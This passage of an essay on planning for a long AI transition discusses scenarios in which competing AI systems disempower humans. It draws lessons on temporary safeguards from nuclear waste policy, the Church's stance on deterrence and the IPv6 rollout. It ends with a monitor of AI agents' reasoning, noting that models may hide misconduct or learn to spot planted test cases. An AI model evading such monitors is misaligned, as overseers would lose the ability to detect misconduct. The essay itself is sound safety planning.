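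Property rights for AI also undermine Davidson's objection, which relies on people owning nearly all the capital. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to people's grows by 20% a year. They would own 1.7% of the world's wealth after three years, 6% after ten and 71% after thirty. A government could tax or cap AI wealth, but each new limit would reduce what the AI systems gained from keeping the peace.

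### A friendly takeoff that still ends badly

Competition among AI systems could remove people's protection even if the first ones treat them well. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, starts with these assumptions:

- Governments can't agree to a worldwide halt or a controlled takeoff.
- Superintelligence has a moderate chance of being somewhat nice.
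- Experiments on nearly human-level AI reveal a reasonable amount about slightly superhuman AI.
- People get better at controlling superhuman AI and use it to build defences that stop other systems from improving themselves explosively.
- Nobody fully solves alignment, so people can't safely use the most capable AI.
- Nobody solves it later either, before groups of partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

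Earth also starts as a protected zone, with something like property rights. Raemon still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, about 10 to 80 years later. Some might instead become digital minds or have to abandon their humanity to keep up. Raemon considers both the 80-year figure and the starting assumptions very unrealistic, but grants them to answer people who expect a messy, decentralised transition to turn out fine.

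The reasoning is evolutionary. People can easily copy and modify digital minds. If even one line of them tries to gather as many resources as possible, its descendants will spread. While unused resources are plentiful, the others can be generous and still survive, but eventually they have to compete for what is left. AI systems that use resources to protect slow, weak humans then lose to those that don't.

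The speed of this process depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose one AI system in a million is this aggressive. If the advantage doubles the ratio of aggressive systems to the rest every year, they make up half of the total in 20 years. If the ratio quadruples every year, this takes 10 years. It takes 80 years if the ratio grows by 19% a year, and 145 years if it grows by 10%. If other AI systems can stop the aggressive ones from spreading, they never reach half.

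Raemon accepts that superintelligent systems could agree to prevent this, but thinks they would have to act early. These systems might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a year's delay could allow many generations of change. A commenter points out that if an unbeatable defence around Earth is possible, people could lose the rest of the universe without dying out.

Another commenter defends muddling through. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have guessed that they would power mills and ships, but not that they would lead to nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed, and might have done great harm if anyone had enforced it. The commenter fears that the alternative to muddling through is an authoritarian government that nobody can escape, but doesn't claim that muddling through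 will probably work.

Raemon largely agrees that nobody can plan every step, but thinks people can still rule out some mistakes, such as assuming that little will change. The steam engine comparison is a good argument against giving anyone permanent power based on a prediction. It gives less reason to expect that muddling through will work, because people had more than two centuries to change their institutions between those engines and the atomic bomb, and the engines never competed with people for control.

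### Time for institutions to learn

A longer coexistence could also make people safer. Davidson argues that a slow loss of influence, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand the problem as it develops and lets them use AI to help solve it. People who see AI as a normal technology also expect institutions to adapt as it spreads.

This argument is convincing for today's tools. A hospital can turn its AI off one day a week and see whether its doctors still find adenomas. If they don't, it can change their training. Regulators can compare hospitals, and one hospital's mistake needn't destroy the others. After thirty years with tools like these, people might well be much better at using them than they are now.

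People can learn from mistakes only if they can recognise a failure and still have the power to correct it, and superintelligence could take away both abilities. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the challenge as keeping people in effective control while AI outperforms them at almost everything, by a growing margin. An overseer might be unable to tell a brilliant policy from a disastrous one without asking another AI system. If that system is trustworthy, people could keep their influence by setting its goals, just as a patient can choose what surgery should achieve without understanding how it is done. But the plan then depends on the system being aligned and on people having a way to replace it, and having a person present when decisions are made adds little.

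Institutions may have very little time to practise on the easier problem. The EU's 16-month delay to Article 14 is short for a law, but the length of tasks AI can complete will grow 16-fold in that time if it keeps doubling every four months. If AI passes the best human experts early in a thirty-year transition, the colonoscopy studies apply only to the first few years, because after that the overseers would be less expert than the systems they oversee.

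## Rewriting a plan so that it still works if the transition is long

Planners can often repair a plan that would fail in a long transition if they start before its safeguards wear out. They can learn what to look for and what to change from other fields where temporary safety arrangements had to last for decades.

### Nuclear waste with nowhere to go

American nuclear plants keep their used fuel on site until the government can bury it permanently. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, said it would not continue licensing them unless it was reasonably confident that the waste could and would go somewhere safe. Two years later, a court told it to consider whether a solution would exist by the time two plants' licences expired, in 2007 and 2009. The NRC answered in 1984 that an underground repository would open by 2007–2009. The NRC's *Continued Storage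 of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) describes how that answer changed:

| Year of decision | When the NRC expected a repository | How long fuel could stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | No fixed date | Separate studies of 60 years, 160 years and no end |

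In the six years from 1984 to 1990, the expected opening moved back by at least sixteen years. When an end date moves back faster than time passes, that is a strong sign that the end isn't getting closer. The first forecast also exactly matched the licence dates in the court's question, so the need for a repository may have influenced it more than any construction schedule did. The NRC reviewed its forecast again in 1999 and did not change it.

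By 2010 the government was abandoning its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada after twenty years of work. The NRC then replaced the date in its forecast with "when necessary", which no delay could prove wrong. Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups sued. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote for the court that the NRC "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

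The court ruled that the NRC had to study what would happen if nobody built a repository, because "reasonable assurance" of success still left a real chance of failure. It didn't decide whether anyone would build one. The NRC stopped issuing final licences that relied on its forecast. The suspension lasted two years, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Replace Waste Confidence Decision, Ends Licensing Suspension*.

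The 2014 rule finally dealt with the possibility that temporary storage would never end, which would mean replacing the storage casks and facilities about once a century. The NRC considered this unlikely and expected most of the environmental effects to be small, but it assumed that institutions would keep regulating the waste for as long as it is in storage. A court later accepted that assumption, according to the legal research site Midpage. The assumption is much easier to believe for 60 years than forever, and the NRC set no date for checking it again.

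### Nuclear deterrence as a step towards disarmament

The Catholic Church put conditions on a temporary arrangement from the start. In June 1982, Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that nuclear deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament, but not as an end in itself (*Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, 1982).

*The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a letter from the national conference of American bishops (USCCB), turned this into a test for government policy. A country could keep nuclear weapons only to deter others from using theirs. It could have enough for that purpose but could not seek superiority, and it had to use the time to disarm. The bishops wanted the public to keep checking these conditions and to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

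They had also warned that if hope for negotiations disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possessing the weapons as well as using them. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* quotes this earlier statement.

This was a better design than the NRC's because it gave the arrangement a purpose, limits and a consequence. But the bishops didn't say how much disarmament was enough, how soon it had to happen, or who would decide that hope had gone. Ten years later they were divided, according to the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security Special Problems from the Harvest of Justice* (1993). Some pointed to large cuts in the arsenals, while others thought the nuclear powers had no intention of giving up their weapons. The conference kept its conditional acceptance, although partial progress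 had made it very hard to say whether the condition still held.

In Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998), 75 bishops who belonged to the Catholic peace group went through the conditions one by one and concluded that the United States was not meeting them. It now used its nuclear weapons to deter chemical and biological attacks too. It planned to spend about $60 billion over a dozen years on designing, testing and maintaining them, and its timetable for that work ran to 2065. Budgets and timetables like these are better evidence than the word "interim" of how long an arrangement will last.

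Archbishop Migliore added that deterrence was driving the development of new weapons and so preventing disarmament (*Intervention by the Holy See at the 2005 Review Conference*, 2005). If he was right, deterrence, which was meant to be temporary, had become an obstacle to the disarmament that was meant to replace it. In November 2017, Pope Francis said that the "very possession" of nuclear weapons "is to be firmly condemned" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, 2017). Davenport reports that this was the first time he had condemned possession (*Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, 2017).

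That was 35 years after John Paul II's message and 19 years after the 75 bishops gave their verdict. The Church also controlled none of the weapons, so it could not end the interim by deciding it was over. An AI plan needs somebody who can recognise that a safeguard has expired and act on that.

### Two versions of the internet's addresses

Every device that communicates over the internet needs an address. The original system, IPv4, has about four billion, and by 1990 engineers expected one important block of them to run out in 1994. APNIC, the regional address registry for Asia and the Pacific, explains in *How we measure* (2025) that engineers responded with stopgaps, which turned a crisis two years away into one about a decade away.

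One stopgap was network address translation, which lets many devices share a few public addresses. *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)* (Egevang and Francis, 1994) proposed it as a short-term solution and warned that its drawbacks, such as breaking some applications and making abuse harder to trace, made it "inappropriate as a long term solution". It was attractive because a company could install it at the edge of its own network without changing its computers or waiting for anyone else. Six years later its use was becoming widespread, according to a follow-up by the Network Working Group.

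The permanent solution, IPv6, has far more addresses but was otherwise designed to differ from IPv4 as little as possible. But a device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so networks have to run both until everyone else has IPv6. An early adopter pays for the new system and still has to maintain the old one, whereas a company that installs address translation benefits immediately.

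On 28 March 2026, the share of people reaching Google over IPv6 first passed 50%. Adoption is very uneven. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) gives figures of 73% for France, 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. APNIC's own measurements, reported in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), put the worldwide figure at only 42%. Few people expected IPv4 and IPv6 to be running side by side more than thirty years after engineers chose IPv6.

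The stopgap was much easier to adopt than its replacement, which was already a warning sign in 1994. Each year that it worked, companies also had less reason to hurry. But the internet kept growing, and the harm was mostly extra complexity and inconvenience, so the stopgap's long use was not a disaster. AI planners have less room for delay, because a failed safeguard could lead to irreversible damage.

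### Asking when a safeguard stops working

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a useful way for water managers to plan for measures that will eventually become inadequate, using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as an example. Planners start by asking how much change each measure can take before it stops meeting its goals, rather than by forecasting conditions in a certain year. They call this limit an adaptation tipping point. The year in which a measure reaches it is the measure's "sell-by date", which depends on how fast conditions change.

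Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. It will work for 100 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, 50 years at 10 millimetres, and 25 years at 20 millimetres. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the 50-centimetre limit and use the same tide gauge to measure how close the sea is to it.

The planners then work out which measures could take over at that point and draw the possible sequences as a diagram that looks like a metro map. The diagram also shows which early choices rule out later ones. For example, if the city lets developers build right behind the barrier, it may have no room for a wider dike in fifty years. A slightly more expensive first step can be better if it leaves more options open.

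The same approach suits many AI safeguards. For example, planners could agree to replace MIRI's proposed cap on training runs once efficiency has improved 100-fold, even if they disagree about whether that will take four years or eighteen.

Planners get less warning with AI than with the sea, though. A new algorithm can suddenly shorten a safeguard's useful life by several years, and attackers look for ways around the safeguard. AI planners therefore need larger margins and more of the replacement ready in advance.

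### Five repairs

RAND's method, described earlier, finds the assumptions that could break a plan, and provides signposts, shaping actions and hedges for them. To make a plan last, its authors should add five things for each safeguard that the plan depends on:

1. The safeguard's working life, stated as the condition under which it stops doing its job, with an estimated date for slow, medium and fast change.
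2. A signpost that measures how close that condition is, and the reading at which somebody has to act.
3. The replacement, and the person or body that decides when to switch.
4. Money to renew the safeguard until the replacement is ready.
5. What people will do if the replacement never arrives.

A condition is better than a date alone because people may learn little when a date passes. Ord warns in Forethought's essay that naming a single year for advanced AI invites people to dismiss the whole concern when that year passes uneventfully. The opposite mistake is to keep trusting a safeguard that has already stopped working just because its date hasn't arrived.

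The decision-maker should have no stake in the answer. The NRC judged its own forecasts, even though it had made reactor licensing depend on its confidence in them. The plan should also specify what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. After the 2012 ruling, the NRC issued no new licences until it had done the missing work, which was a much better default than continuing to issue them.

Renewal should have its own budget because a long transition requires many renewals. A safeguard that lasts two years needs one renewal to cover three years, four to cover ten, and 14 to cover 30. If each renewal has a 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all arrive on time is 95% over three years, 81% over ten, and 49% over 30. If each has a 99% chance, the 30-year figure rises to 87%.

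Paying for all this in advance may cost less than planners expect. Suppose renewal costs $20 million a year in today's money, and the money set aside earns 3% a year above inflation. A fund would need about $57 million to pay for three years, $390 million for thirty, and $670 million to pay forever. Paying forever costs only 1.7 times as much as paying for thirty years because money set aside for distant payments has decades to grow.

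### A two-year safeguard rewritten for thirty years

Suppose an AI company uses AI agents to do much of its safety research. Under its plan, a monitoring system will read the agents' written reasoning for the next two years and alert staff to signs of misconduct. The company expects to have better methods by then.

This is a reasonable plan for two years. It works as long as agents that misbehave reveal it in their reasoning, which many current models do. The plan gives no evidence that this will last for two years, however, and it assigns nobody to develop the better methods. The company could rewrite it like this:

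| Part of the plan | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Working life | Two years | Until the monitor catches fewer than 90% of planted cases of misconduct |
| Signpost | None | A test with 2,000 planted cases every three months |
| Replacement | "Better methods" | Tools that detect misconduct from a model's internal activity, with a team that starts now |
| Who decides | Not stated | A safety board whose members have no stake in research output |
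| Money | The annual research budget | A separate fund that the company can't spend on anything else |
| If no replacement works | Not stated | Agents do only work that staff can check themselves |

A planted case is a record of misconduct that testers add to the real records so that they know what the monitor should find. With more planted cases, the company can notice a decline in the monitor's catch rate sooner. If the true catch rate is 94%, a test with 200 cases could easily be off by 3 percentage points, while a test with 2,000 would usually be off by no more than about 1.

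The board shouldn't wait until the catch rate reaches 90%, because the replacement takes time to build. The company should start building it no later than when the rate falls to

90% + (yearly decline × years needed to build the replacement)

Suppose the monitor now catches 98% of planted cases and a replacement takes one year to build and test:

| Yearly decline in the catch rate | Working life of the monitor | Latest point to start on the replacement |
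|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 years | When the rate falls to 92% |
| 4 points | 2 years | When it falls to 94% |
| 8 points | 1 year | Today |
| 16 points | 6 months | Six months ago |

The original plan assumed the second row without saying so. AI is improving so quickly that the company can't rule out the last two rows, so it should start on the replacement now. It also needs something it can use immediately if the monitor fails before the replacement is ready.

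That is the main purpose of the last line in the rewritten plan. Restricting agents to work that staff can check would slow research severely, but it requires no scientific breakthrough. Suppose each of the 14 renewals has a 5% chance of being late, and the restriction works in nine out of ten of those cases. The restriction then raises the chance of getting through thirty years without a gap in protection from 49% to 93%. Over such a long period, a dependable fallback helps more than raising each renewal's chance of being on time from 95% to 99%.

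The fallback could also become less reliable over time. After ten years of leaving research to AI, the staff may no longer be able to check that research. The company could maintain the fallback by using it for one week every year, which would give staff practice and show how much of the research they can still check. If that amount shrinks every year, the board has another signpost and a reason to hire and train more people.

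Planted cases contain only the kinds of misconduct that the testers have thought of, and a capable model may learn to recognise which cases are planted. More testing won't fix this, so a steady score of 97% would be weaker evidence in year fifteen than in year one. The board should have outsiders write new cases, and should give more weight to any real misconduct that the monitor missed than to the score.

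In a three-year transition, the rewritten plan probably requires only a small team and some testing, and the fallback may never be necessary. Over ten years, the plan depends on the company obeying the board when a rival is gaining on it. A law or an agreement between companies could make the fallback compulsory for everyone, but such agreements can break down too, as the nuclear treaties did. Over thirty years, the company may fail or be bought, so the plan needs to specify who would then take over the fund, the test cases and the authority to restrict the agents.

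### Dividing effort between short and long cases

Preparing for a transition that lasts decades takes people and money away from work that could matter within months. Ord's essay for Forethought considers a similar choice about when transformative AI will arrive, and much of its reasoning also applies to how long the transition will last. Ord argues that people who are deeply uncertain should spread their work over the whole range of possible arrival dates rather than plan only for the most likely one. They should give extra weight to the early dates, because the world is least prepared for them.

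Ord worries that governments and the wider world do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, and that people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. The work this second group may neglect includes founding research fields, training students and building organisations, which typically take five years or more to produce results. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, but Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if there were certainly enough time.

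With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a five-year project that starts now would keep less than half its value, so before that discount it would have to be more than twice as valuable as the best immediate alternative. Some projects meet this demanding standard, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

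The discount can be smaller for projects meant to help during the transition. If AI surpasses human experts in 2028 but the transition lasts until 2046, work that starts to help in 2031 can still be useful for fifteen years. The main danger is that by 2031 AI will be able to do the same work in a week. Planners should therefore favour projects that need calendar time or other people's trust, such as building an inspectorate that rival countries accept, over reports that AI could soon write much better.

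Spreading effort also makes sense because the first few people on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last few on a crowded one. If the value of work on each case rises with the square root of the effort, moving 16% of all effort from the short case to the long one reduces what people achieve in the short case by about 8%, and lets them achieve 40% of what they would with all the effort in the long case. This is the best split if the short case has a 70% chance of happening and both cases matter equally.

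The calculation treats the two cases as separate, but every long transition has to get through its first three years. Work that prevents a catastrophe in those years helps in both cases, so it deserves more than its share in the calculation. Ord also points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable.

Most of the five repairs take so little work that they are worth making even if the transition turns out to be short. A few people can probably write down the failure condition, the decision-maker and the fallback within weeks. Building replacement safeguards is expensive, so planners should start with those that would take longer to build than the present safeguard might last. Our imaginary company should begin work on its new detection tools this year, but it can wait to set up a thirty-year fund if it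 still hasn't secured its models against theft.

Repairs can also delay the replacement of a temporary safeguard. If the company guarantees thirty years of funding for its monitor, its managers may feel less need to replace it, much as network address translation reduced the pressure to adopt IPv6. To prevent this, the fund could pay for each renewal only after the board has published what the replacement team achieved since the previous renewal. If the team misses its targets twice in a row, the agents could lose some of their permissions until it catches up.
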